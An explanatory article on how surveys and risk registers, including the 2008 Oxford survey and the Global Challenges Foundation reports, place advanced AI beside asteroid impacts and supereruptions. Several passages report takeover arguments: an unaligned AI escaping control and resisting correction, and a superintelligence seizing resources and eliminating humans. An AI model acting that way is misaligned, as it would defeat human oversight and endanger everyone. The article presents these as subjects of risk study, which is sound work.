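# Artificial intelligence beside asteroid impact and supervolcanic eruption in surveys and registers of global catastrophic risk

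## What lists of global catastrophes contain and how their entries are measured

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms or sets back human civilization worldwide. Nuclear war and a severe pandemic are the usual examples. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, governments and foundations have drawn up lists of such dangers, and many of these lists include advanced artificial intelligence (AI) alongside two much older threats, large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Some lists are surveys, in which experts estimate how likely each danger is. Others are risk registers, which an organisation, often a government, maintains over years. It scores each danger for likelihood and impact so that officials can compare, for example, a flood with a cyberattack.

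Lists of global catastrophes usually sort their entries by origin. Natural hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, exist without human action, while anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war and advanced AI, are created by humans. Pandemics can belong to either group, since a virus may jump from an animal or come out of a laboratory. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, groups its six dangers somewhat differently. It classes asteroids and supervolcanoes as rare natural processes; pandemics, climate change and nuclear war as human processes that people have lived with for decades or centuries; and AI separately, as a novel human process. These groups roughly reflect how much history there is to study.

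### Where the threshold lies

"Seriously harms" is vague, so anyone who makes a list has to decide how bad an event must be to be included. A paper for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, discussed by Willis and colleagues, set the threshold at more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets it. Read literally, so do cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, and cardiovascular disease, which kills more than 20 million. The threshold was evidently not meant to include heart disease, and Willis and colleagues infer an unstated condition that the event must be new and sudden. They do not require suddenness themselves, because that would exclude slow harms, such as the gradual decay of a civilization as AI takes over more of its infrastructure.

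The events on a list depend on its threshold. If the threshold is a million deaths, the wars and famines of the twentieth century alone provide many precedents, and an asteroid 300 metres across, large enough to devastate a country, clearly qualifies. If it is a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people, the 1918 influenza drops out because it killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the people then alive, while the Black Death comes close to qualifying. If it is extinction, there are no human precedents, and some dangers that seem enormous at lower thresholds become marginal.

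This last and narrowest category is called existential risk, a term with two meanings. US law defines it as the potential for human extinction. Philosophers mostly use a wider definition from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which covers any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom derived this definition from a grid that sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

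*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering on a planetary scale counts as a lesser matter as long as the species survives. The objection has force against using the definition to decide what a government should prepare for, but less against Bostrom's own purpose, which was to distinguish disasters that let people learn by trial and error from those that allow no second trial.

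Whether a supereruption belongs on a list of global catastrophes depends on the list's threshold. Willis and colleagues put the possible deaths from its effects on the climate at hundreds of millions to billions, with low confidence. That would meet any threshold counted in millions, and perhaps a threshold of a tenth of humanity. Bostrom's threshold was a terminal disaster, and he left supervolcanoes off his list because he considered them too unlikely to cause one.

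### How each danger could do global harm

A large asteroid destroys its surroundings with a blast wave, a pulse of heat and falling rock thrown out by the impact. The worldwide danger comes from dust and from the soot of fires, which rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight. Rain can't wash them out at that height. Temperatures fall, crops fail, and people far from the crater starve. Scientists call this an impact winter. They link the extinction of the dinosaurs to an asteroid 10 to 15 km across that struck what is now the Yucatán peninsula. Bostrom judged that an object would probably have to be 3 to 10 km across to cause human extinction.

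A supereruption is an eruption of magnitude 8, the top of the Volcanic Explosivity Index. It throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, about a hundred times as much as Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did in 1991. Flows of hot gas and rock would kill roughly everyone within 100 km, and ash would ruin farmland much further away. Willis and colleagues estimate that an eruption in the central United States might wipe out 95% of the country's soybean and corn farming, possibly for several seasons. They expect sulphur to do even more harm. Sulphur dioxide that reaches the stratosphere turns into droplets of sulphuric acid, which spread over a hemisphere or the whole globe and cause a volcanic winter by reflecting sunlight for several years. Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for a year. It is hard to say how much worse a supereruption would be, partly because estimates of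 the sulphur dioxide it would release range from 10^12 to 10^13 kg.

Most deaths from an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption would result from damage to the food supply. The case for AI as a global danger does not rest on a single mechanism of this kind. One claim is that people could use capable AI systems to cause another catastrophe, for instance by designing a pathogen. Another is that an AI system could escape human control. Writers on the subject call a system unaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse, and they fear that a sufficiently capable unaligned system would successfully resist correction. In Bostrom's illustration, people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to do so, killing the person who asked. These arguments concern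 what such systems could do. When Willis and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2024, they found little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling to use in its place.

### How natural hazards get their numbers

Researchers can count past asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. They usually summarize the record as a return period, the average time between events of a given size or larger. Willis and colleagues give a return period of about 10 million years for an impactor 3 km across, which would cause global devastation, and about 15,000 years for a supereruption.

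The impact figure is based on two largely independent records, the geological traces of past impacts and telescope observations of the asteroids and comets that now pass near the Earth. Once astronomers have found an object and worked out its orbit, they can often rule it out as a threat for the coming century, which volcanologists cannot do for a volcano.

Estimates of how often supereruptions occur have changed a great deal. In 2004 Ben Mason, David Pyle and Clive Oppenheimer used 42 eruptions of this size over 36 million years to estimate a return period of between 45,000 and 714,000 years. Over so long a period, some deposits erode or are buried under younger rock, which makes supereruptions seem rarer than they are.

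Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, accounted for eruptions missing from the record. They began with a database of 1,379 explosive eruptions from the last 100,000 years and, for each size class, plotted the running total against time. The plot would be a straight line if volcanoes erupted at a steady rate and the record were complete, but it bends because older eruptions are less likely to have been found. For all but the largest eruptions, they therefore discarded every record from before the bend, which left them mostly with the last 2,000 years. They then fitted one smooth curve to the frequencies at all sizes, which gave an estimate of one supereruption every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. Only the low end of the older range falls just inside that interval.

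The estimate depends more on smaller eruptions than it first appears. Only four recorded eruptions fell in the class around the supereruption threshold. From the shape of the curve, Rougier and colleagues suspected that about eight more had not been identified, or somewhat fewer if volcanologists had misjudged the size of some known ones. Relying on smaller eruptions is reasonable if very large eruptions are larger versions of ordinary ones. Willis and colleagues report no evidence of a fundamentally different mechanism, but the estimate depends heavily on this assumption.

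Ice cores provide an estimate that is independent of the rock record. Jiamei Lin and colleagues looked for sulphur layers that appear in both Greenland and Antarctica, a sign of an eruption with global reach. They found three between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago that they interpreted as supereruptions, and calculated a return period of 14,300 years. Two of the three have no known counterpart in the rock record, and three events are too few to estimate a rate very precisely. Still, the estimates from rock and ice roughly agree, which is why Willis and colleagues settled on 15,000 years.

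### From return period to probability

The return period of 15,000 years for supereruptions is an average interval. The statistical model behind it treats eruptions as random events at a constant rate, so the chance of one next year is the same however long the quiet has lasted. The last known supereruption, at Taupō in New Zealand, took place about 26,500 years ago, but under this model that does not make the next one overdue.

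On this model, the annual chance p is close to one divided by the return period, provided the return period is long. The chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which for small values is very nearly n times p. For a supereruption, p is 1/15,000, or about 0.000067, which gives a chance of about 0.2% over 30 years and 0.67% over a century. For the 3 km impactor, p is one in 10 million, which gives about 0.001% over a century. The table shows the same calculation for the three sizes of impactor, using the return periods that Willis and colleagues report.

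| Event | Return period | Chance in 30 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impactor of 30 m (devastates a city) | 100 years | 26% | 63% |
| Impactor of 300 m (devastates a country) | 100,000 years | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Impactor of 3 km (global devastation) | 10 million years | 0.0003% | 0.001% |
| Supereruption | 15,000 years | 0.2% | 0.67% |

The top row requires the full formula because simple multiplication would make a city-sized impact certain within a century, when the chance of avoiding one is more than a third. For the bottom row, the interval that Rougier and colleagues give means that the chance of a supereruption in a century ranges from 0.2% to 1.9%. Even the low end is about 200 times the chance of a 3 km impact.

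All this assumes that the rate is constant. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, using a single ice core from Dome C in Antarctica. They counted 678 sulphate peaks above a threshold that corresponds to eruptions of roughly magnitude 6.5. The running total rose in nearly a straight line, with no surge at the end of either of the last two ice ages. That supports a constant rate, at least for eruptions well below magnitude 8. The core indicates eruption size less reliably, because the sulphate that reaches Antarctica depends on the volcano's latitude and the sulphur in its magma as well as on the mass it erupts. Wolff and colleagues matched 75 peaks to magnitude 7 or more, or one every 2,700 years, whereas Rougier and colleagues estimate one every 1,200 years for the same size. Eruptions in the far north leave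 less sulphate in Antarctic ice, which may explain part of the gap.

The percentages in the table are the chances of each event, not of extinction, which is much less likely. Humans survived the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, some 74,000 years ago, and the later one at Taupō. The risk of extinction from an eruption is the chance of the eruption multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone, and the second number cannot be estimated by counting past cases. If, purely for illustration, one supereruption in a thousand killed everyone, the extinction risk over a century would be 0.00067%, or about 1 in 150,000. Some writers, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, instead use how long humanity has already survived to set an upper bound on natural extinction risk.

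### How AI got its numbers and joined the lists

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so there are no past events to count and no return period to convert into a probability. Probabilities for AI come from expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for their judgement and recording it as a number. Bostrom's philosophical justification for this is that a risk exists whenever, given what people know, there is some subjective probability of a bad outcome, even if that outcome later proves to have been impossible. His example is the first atomic bomb, which some of those involved worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but at the time the risk was real for the purpose of making a decision. Such a probability describes a state of knowledge, and informed people can differ enormously over it. For nuclear war, which also lacks a usable series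 of past cases, Willis and colleagues found estimates for this century that ranged from negligible to above 80%.

AI entered the lists through the judgements of individual authors. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, roughly by how probable he thought them. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and asteroid or comet impact tenth. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and that someone switches it off. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and made no firm claims for it. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He too worried more about new technology, including superintelligent machines, than about asteroids and comets. *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004),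 by the US federal judge Richard Posner, applied cost–benefit analysis to asteroid impacts and other dangers that could threaten the human race as a whole.

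## The 2008 Oxford conference survey

Bostrom's 2002 ranking was one philosopher's opinion. In 2008 he and a colleague, Anders Sandberg, gave an informal questionnaire to scholars at a conference on global catastrophic risk. The Future of Humanity Institute, the research group Bostrom directed at Oxford University, held the conference from 17 to 20 July. The scholars came from many disciplines and discussed subjects including nuclear terrorism, pandemics, nanotechnology and asteroids.

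Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the results in a five-page technical report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. They had asked participants for their best guess at the chance of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, each at three levels of severity: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. They also asked for the overall risk of extinction by 2100. The table gives the median answers, and its last column divides the extinction median by the median for at least a billion deaths.

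| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
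| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Any cause | n/a | n/a | 19% | n/a |

Molecular nanotechnology, which tied with AI for the highest estimated risk of extinction, is the hypothetical use of vast numbers of tiny machines to build almost any product, including weapons.

Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the medians, and they warn that some blanks may have meant zero. Counting those blanks as zeros could lower the medians a great deal. Suppose fifty people returned the form, thirty answered the AI question, and the other twenty skipped it because they thought the idea absurd. With those twenty counted as zeros, the median of all fifty would lie between the fifth and sixth lowest of the thirty answers. The report gives neither the number of respondents nor the number of blanks, so readers cannot make this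 correction. An appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots.

### How respondents pictured an AI disaster

A disaster that kills everyone also kills a billion people, so a consistent respondent cannot rate extinction as more likely than a disaster that kills a billion. For superintelligent AI, the median estimates for the two are equal, at 5%. Taken at face value, the survey's medians imply that participants expected about half of the AI disasters that killed a million people to go on to kill a billion, and all of those to cause extinction.

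Natural pandemics have almost the opposite profile. Participants thought a pandemic that killed a million people was more likely than not, but their estimates imply that only about one in twelve of these would kill a billion, and only one in a hundred of those would kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) point out in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that to kill everyone, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade every countermeasure, and that pathogens often become less transmissible as they become more lethal. None of these obstacles obviously applies to an AI that plans against people.

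Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the conference's only lecture on AI. According to *The End of Humanity*, a dispatch by the science correspondent of the US magazine Reason, he told participants that an unfriendly superintelligence would kill off humanity, with no final battle and nowhere to hide, and that people would get only one chance to build a friendly one. The equal medians would fit an audience that accepted this picture but doubted that it would come about. It is unclear whether the lecture produced them, because Yudkowsky spoke on the last day and Sandberg and Bostrom do not say when participants filled in the form. Participants also did not always follow the speakers. The lecturers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism conceded that neither could cause extinction, yet the medians for extinction were 1% and 0.03%.

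The medians also support the all-or-nothing reading less firmly than they seem to. If three respondents gave a billion deaths probabilities of 5%, 5% and 10%, and extinction 1%, 5% and 5% respectively, both medians would be 5%, even though two of the three thought an AI disaster could kill a billion people without causing extinction. Respondents to such surveys also favour round numbers, which can easily hide a real difference between 5% and 4%.

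The 5% figure for AI covers only deaths caused by superintelligent AI, so deaths from a virus that terrorists designed with a lesser system would more naturally belong under engineered pandemics. Sandberg and Bostrom also did not ask how likely superintelligent AI was to exist by 2100. Someone who answered 5% could have thought it was certain to arrive and fairly safe, or could have given it a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it did.

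### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Natural pandemics were the only natural hazard on the questionnaire, which had no question about asteroids, comets or supervolcanoes. Sandberg and Bostrom state that they did not mean the list to cover all the biggest risks, and they invited respondents to add their own. The report's summary of these additions includes asteroid and comet impacts, totalitarian world government, climate-induced disasters, risks from physics research and several others, but not supervolcanoes. Participants had heard of supervolcanoes, because Bostrom described the Toba eruption in his opening remarks, as Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* records. Two of the scheduled lectures dealt with impacts, but none dealt with volcanoes.

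A book launched on the first evening of the same conference covered all of these dangers. Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume of 22 chapters, and Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes its contents. After nine chapters on background and method come thirteen on particular dangers, in three groups:

- **Risks from nature:** super-eruptions (chapter 10), comets and asteroids (11), and supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and solar radiation (12).
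- **Risks from unintended consequences:** climate change (13), pandemics (14), artificial intelligence (15), physics experiments (16) and social collapse (17).
- **Risks from hostile acts:** nuclear war (18), nuclear terrorism (19), biotechnology (20), nanotechnology (21) and totalitarian government (22).

Six of these thirteen subjects have a counterpart in the questionnaire. The other seven include the subjects of all three chapters on risks from nature.

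The book could cover so many subjects because its threshold for a global catastrophe was low. Baum gives it as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as in the United Nations paper, but the editors were less definite. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page about the book, explains that 10,000 deaths would be too few and 10 million would be enough, and that a precise cut-off was not yet necessary. One reason it gives for combining the subjects is that asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all disrupt the climate in a similar way. That is a sound reason to study those three together, but it does not apply to AI. The case for including AI has to rest on the page's other arguments, that all these subjects raise similar problems of method and that anyone with a limited budget must compare them.

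Respondents might have given natural hazards very low probabilities if Sandberg and Bostrom had asked about them. Baum reports from the book that super-eruptions and large impacts each happen at most about once in 50,000 years, which puts the chance of a super-eruption between 2008 and 2100 below 0.2%. The more recent estimate of one every 15,000 years raises it to 0.6%. Even if every super-eruption killed a billion people, this would be the lowest figure in the billion-deaths column, where nothing is below 1%. The gap is smaller for extinction, because participants gave natural pandemics only a 0.05% chance of causing it. Super-eruptions would match that if about one in twelve killed everyone, though human survival of Toba and Taupō suggests that the true share is smaller. The chance of a 3 km asteroid impact is about 0.001%, so the extinction risk would be far below 0.05% even if every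 such impact killed everyone.

Sandberg's account of the mood in Oxford fits these figures. In a blog post four days after the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), he listed the top existential concerns as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", his name for extinction events that nobody has thought of yet. He wrote that astronomical threats seemed to be receding.

### Whether the numbers add up

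The eight extinction medians can serve as a rough check on the overall figure of 19%. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.836

This leaves a 16.4% chance of extinction. To get from there to 19%, dangers missing from the list would have to contribute about 3%.

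However, the calculation counts some risks twice. The 1% for nuclear war is already part of the 4% for all wars, and without the separate entry for nuclear war the total falls to 15.6%. Wars fought with engineered diseases or nanotech weapons overlap in the same way. If a war could end humanity only through weapons listed elsewhere in the table, the row to drop is the one for all wars, which makes the total 12.9%. Unlisted dangers would then have to supply about 7%, more than any danger on the list. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are far too rare to account for that much. Participants may have been thinking of Sandberg's "other bangs", since several of them wrote in "other risks" of an unspecified or unknowable kind.

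But the gap may also be an artefact, because the medians for separate dangers need not add up to the median for overall risk. Suppose three people each give a different danger a 10% chance and the other two zero. The median for every danger is zero, while the median for overall risk is 10%. Respondents whose own answers are consistent can therefore produce a table that looks inconsistent, and the difference between 16.4% and 19% is small enough to need no other explanation.

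### Cautions and later citations

Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Besides the blank answers, they mention ordinary optimism and pessimism and two known biases. In unpacking bias, people judge a danger more likely when someone spells out its parts, which would raise the estimates for any risk the questionnaire listed by name. In the availability heuristic, people judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, and these respondents were attending four days of lectures on global catastrophes. Sandberg wrote more bluntly on his blog that simply asking people for likelihoods invites bias, politics and "mixing up probability with concern".

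The respondents had also chosen to attend, and this kind of self-selection can skew a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey that asked an audience at Harvard University for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers had answered a very similar question with a median of 5%. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the wording and to the progress of AI between the two surveys. The Oxford participants were probably a less lopsided group, since most of the speakers worked on dangers other than AI. The researchers' 5% is also not comparable with the 5% from the 2008 survey, because the question they answered included permanent disempowerment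 as well as extinction and set no deadline.

Better methods than the questionnaire's were available at the time. Many of the participants stayed on for a workshop on government policy on 21 July. The workshop recommended, among other things, that governments assess catastrophic risks with prediction markets, peer review and the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's answers and then revise their own (Tickell, 2008, *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*). The questionnaire had used none of these. Baum admired the book but thought the lack of expert elicitation was its most glaring methodological gap.

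The survey nevertheless remained in use for years, largely because so few other numbers existed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took the pandemic medians as the first of three estimates of extinction risk from disease, but called them "likely highly subjective and unreliable" because nobody had calibrated the respondents or allowed for response bias. Their other two estimates started from published risks of laboratory research and from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. A 2% risk by 2100 is about 1 in 4,500 a year, while the highest of the alternative figures is 1.4 in a million a year, more than 150 times lower. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the alternatives as conservative because they leave out future advances in biotechnology, so the true risk could be much higher. Still, disease was the only field where anyone could attempt a cross-check, and a gap this large is a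 reason for caution about the AI figure, which had no such check.

Later writers have compared newer estimates with the survey's AI figure, often leaving out its conditions. Beard and colleagues listed the survey in an appendix of existing forecasts and said that its predictions had no time frame, although the first paragraph of the survey report sets it at 2100. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an online post about a later and more pessimistic survey, was more careful, noting that the 2008 participants had estimated only extinction, only by 2100 and only from superintelligent AI. The commenter wondered whether this explained their lower figure but thought it unlikely. Some later forecasts had more elaborate safeguards, notably those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organisers also recruited people with a record of accurate prediction.

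## The Global Challenges Foundation's lists since 2015

The 2008 Oxford questionnaire did not cover asteroids or supervolcanoes, but *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) gave probabilities for both, and for AI. The Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit organisation in Stockholm that the financial analyst László Szombatfalvy founded in 2012, published the list. Dennis Pamlin managed the project for the foundation and wrote most of the text. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, which ran the 2008 questionnaire, wrote the profiles of the twelve dangers.

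### What "infinite impact" meant

The list was limited to dangers that could lead to an "infinite impact", which Pamlin and Armstrong defined as the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it does not recover. They took the idea from Bostrom's existential risk but wanted a narrower category that policymakers could use, so they included only dangers that people can do something about.

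Pamlin and Armstrong thought that none of the twelve risks was likely to have an infinite impact directly, and that some physically could not. They therefore added a lower bar, the infinite threshold, for events large enough to start a chain leading to the collapse of civilisation and later to an infinite impact. Experts suggested a provisional figure of two billion deaths within a fairly short time. But Pamlin and Armstrong did not apply the threshold consistently. They wrote of two billion people "negatively affected" when explaining why they left some dangers out, and of two billion people suffering when discussing ecological collapse. A deep worldwide recession might meet those looser versions.

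The word "infinite" was a comment on economics. Cost–benefit analysis usually discounts future losses, partly because later generations will be richer and can make up for them, but no later generation can make up for extinction. For readers who needed a finite number, Pamlin and Armstrong offered one. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 50 million years, with six billion people alive at a time and each living for 100 years, which makes 3 quadrillion future people. At $28 million a life, a value they took from Posner, the loss comes to what they give as $86 sextillion. (The multiplication actually yields 84.)

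A literally infinite loss would make the dangers impossible to rank, because infinity multiplied by one in ten is no larger than infinity multiplied by one in a million. Pamlin and Armstrong said they did not mean "infinite" literally, but they also wrote that no gain could outweigh even a small probability of such a loss, which leads to the same difficulty. They partly conceded this by adding that society must discuss what probability it can accept from dangers it cannot yet eliminate.

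### How they chose and grouped the twelve

Seth Baum, who reviewed the Oxford conference's book, led a literature search that started from 178 books and reports and found 40 publications surveying at least three global dangers. The team obtained 22 of these, added ten World Economic Forum reports as a single source, and recorded every danger mentioned. Climate change appeared in 21 sources, asteroids or comets in 14, volcanoes in about as many, and AI in 11. The team also checked the websites of 19 organisations that worked on several global dangers. AI was among the dozen or so most common subjects there, but asteroids and volcanoes were not.

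Pamlin and Armstrong did not select risks by these counts alone. More of the surveys mentioned high-energy physics experiments than AI, but such experiments got no entry of their own. A danger had to pass two further tests: published work had to indicate that an infinite impact was possible, and people had to be able to influence either the danger's probability or its effects. Nearby gamma-ray bursts failed the second test. Supervolcanoes passed it because people can prepare for an eruption, though they cannot prevent one. The list therefore deliberately omits some possible causes of extinction.

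In January 2014 the project held two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with financial experts in London. The participants removed nothing from the list and added global system collapse, a breakdown of the world's economic and political order, although little research existed on how it could have an infinite impact. That addition is hard to reconcile with the claim that peer-reviewed studies had estimated the probability of an infinite impact for every danger on the list.

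Pamlin and Armstrong sorted the twelve into four groups:

- Current risks: extreme climate change, nuclear war, global pandemic, ecological catastrophe and global system collapse.
- Exogenic risks, whose basic probability is beyond human control: major asteroid impact and supervolcano.
- Emerging risks, from technologies not yet advanced enough to pose a severe threat: synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and "unknown consequences".
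- Global policy risk: future bad global governance.

The emerging technologies also differed from the natural hazards in that they might help against other dangers on the list. Pamlin and Armstrong suggest in their executive summary that an extremely intelligent AI could easily combat most of those dangers.

### The probabilities

Most entries received two probabilities, one for reaching the infinite threshold and one for the infinite impact. They cover the next 100 years, except for climate change, which has a 200-year horizon because its effects take so long to appear. Pamlin and Armstrong avoided annual figures because small risks add up over a century. They contrasted this with a rule among insurers, who hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 199 in 200. A 10% chance over a century, the highest figure on the list, is only about 1 in 950 a year, well below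 that rule's threshold of 1 in 200.

The table gives the figures for AI, the two natural hazards and three of the current risks. Its last column divides the second probability by the first.

| Danger | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Impact ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
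| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1.3% |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1.5% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | n/a |

The asteroid figures correspond to one threshold event every million years and one infinite impact every 77 million. According to the executive summary, objects of 5 km or more strike about once every 20 million years, so the threshold figure must include smaller objects. If only objects of at least 5 km could cause an infinite impact, about one in four of their collisions would have to cause one.

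The supervolcano figures look low today. The return periods that Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer estimated in 2004 imply a chance of between 0.014% and 0.22% of a supereruption in a century. At those rates, a threshold figure of 0.002% implies that between one supereruption in 7 and one in 110 would kill two billion people. With the more recent return period of 15,000 years, the share falls to about one in 335, which is hard to reconcile with Willis and colleagues' tentative estimate of up to billions of deaths. If the share were one in ten, the threshold figure for supervolcanoes would be 0.07%, above that for asteroids.

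The last column gives Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of the chance that humanity would never recover from a disaster that killed two billion people. They gave pandemics the lowest figure because a disease leaves buildings, machines and ecosystems intact. For AI, they gave the same probability range for a disaster of that size as for one without recovery, in line with the claim in their executive summary that extinction is more likely than lesser impacts. They argued that almost any goal would lead an extremely intelligent system to increase its own intelligence and acquire as many resources as it could, and that it would build a world without humans unless its goals specified the survival and value of humanity.

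The 2008 questionnaire had also produced equal medians for AI killing a billion people and for AI causing human extinction. Its agreement with the 2015 project adds little support, because Armstrong worked at the same institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, who both contributed to that project.

### Why AI received a range

Pamlin and Armstrong rated their knowledge of each danger on three scales: how much of the sequence from today's actions to an infinite impact anyone understood, how much data existed for each step, and whether the available probabilities were calculations or experts' best guesses. They thought that without a known sequence, an estimate could only be an educated guess, not a calculation.

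Their examples of the two extremes were asteroids, for which the estimates came from "rigorous calculations based on large amounts of high-quality data", and AI, for which they came from "guesstimates by interested experts". There was no general agreement that AI could have impacts on this scale, which is consistent with a range that starts at zero. The range extends to about 77,000 times the figure for an infinite impact from an asteroid, so it does not establish which danger is greater.

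A range from 0 to 10% is also easy to misread. Elsewhere, Pamlin and Armstrong objected that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, calls probabilities in this same range "very unlikely". They worried that people would take the phrase as permission to ignore a risk.

The single numbers for the natural hazards, some given to two significant figures, as in 0.00013%, are more precise than anyone's knowledge justified, because they too depend on a guess about whether civilisation would recover. Pamlin and Armstrong named a dozen factors that would affect the outcome, including the survivors' politics, whether anyone preserved technical skills, and whether a second industrial revolution would be possible without easily accessible coal and oil.

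Global system collapse and future bad global governance have neither probability, and ecological catastrophe has only a threshold probability, 0.5%. Pamlin and Armstrong called all their figures placeholders that could change by orders of magnitude. They published them anyway because they thought officials treat a danger without a number as if its probability were zero.

### How hard each danger is to reduce

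Pamlin and Armstrong proposed charting each danger by how technically difficult it is to reduce and how difficult it is to get people to collaborate on reducing it. The profiles suggest how AI and the natural hazards differ on both measures. For asteroids, the open questions were largely technical: whether astronomers had found enough of the dangerous objects and whether anyone could deflect one. For supervolcanoes, the options were better prediction and preparation for the aftermath, and the first factor listed was whether countries would coordinate. For AI, Armstrong doubted that either the builders of an extremely intelligent system or an international regulator could easily control it.

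The assessment of asteroids has changed most since then. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. If astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course early enough, it is therefore no longer clearly beyond human control, although the label "exogenic" implied that it was.

### From twelve entries to five

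The 2020 and 2021 editions of the foundation's report on global catastrophic risks gave asteroid impact, supervolcanic eruption and artificial intelligence consecutive chapters. The foundation now publishes the report every two years, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025). The latest edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), has five entries: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Supervolcanoes and pandemics no longer have chapters.

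The entry for AI is much narrower than in 2015. The chapter is titled "Artificial Intelligence" in the Global Challenges Foundation's web edition, but it is about armed forces that use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, argues in it that such systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, and that their speed leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. She considers their use in nuclear command the gravest risk, because a false alarm or a misread signal could start an unintended war.

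The 2026 chapter describes AI as making a war between people more likely. The 2015 executive summary mentioned AI-enabled warfare only briefly and was mostly about a system that escapes human control. The old range of 0–10% does not apply to the new entry, and the 2026 chapter gives no probability.

The foundation has not given a clear reason for these changes. In *Forward*, the edition's preface, Jens Orback calls the five risks "today's most threatening" but does not explain why AI is now treated as a military question or why supervolcanoes are no longer listed. The concluding chapter by the foundation's staff does not explain the changes either.

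### The case for stronger global governance

The foundation's purpose may partly explain the selection of risks. In 2015 it described the problems it worked on as apparently insurmountable without an international body that has the power to make decisions. Pamlin and Armstrong accordingly ended their report with proposals such as a shared early warning system and a possible Global Risk Organisation. The foundation's long-term goal is still a "legitimate, effective, and just global governance system", and the 2026 edition describes the existing international rules for each of its five risks and the gaps in those rules.

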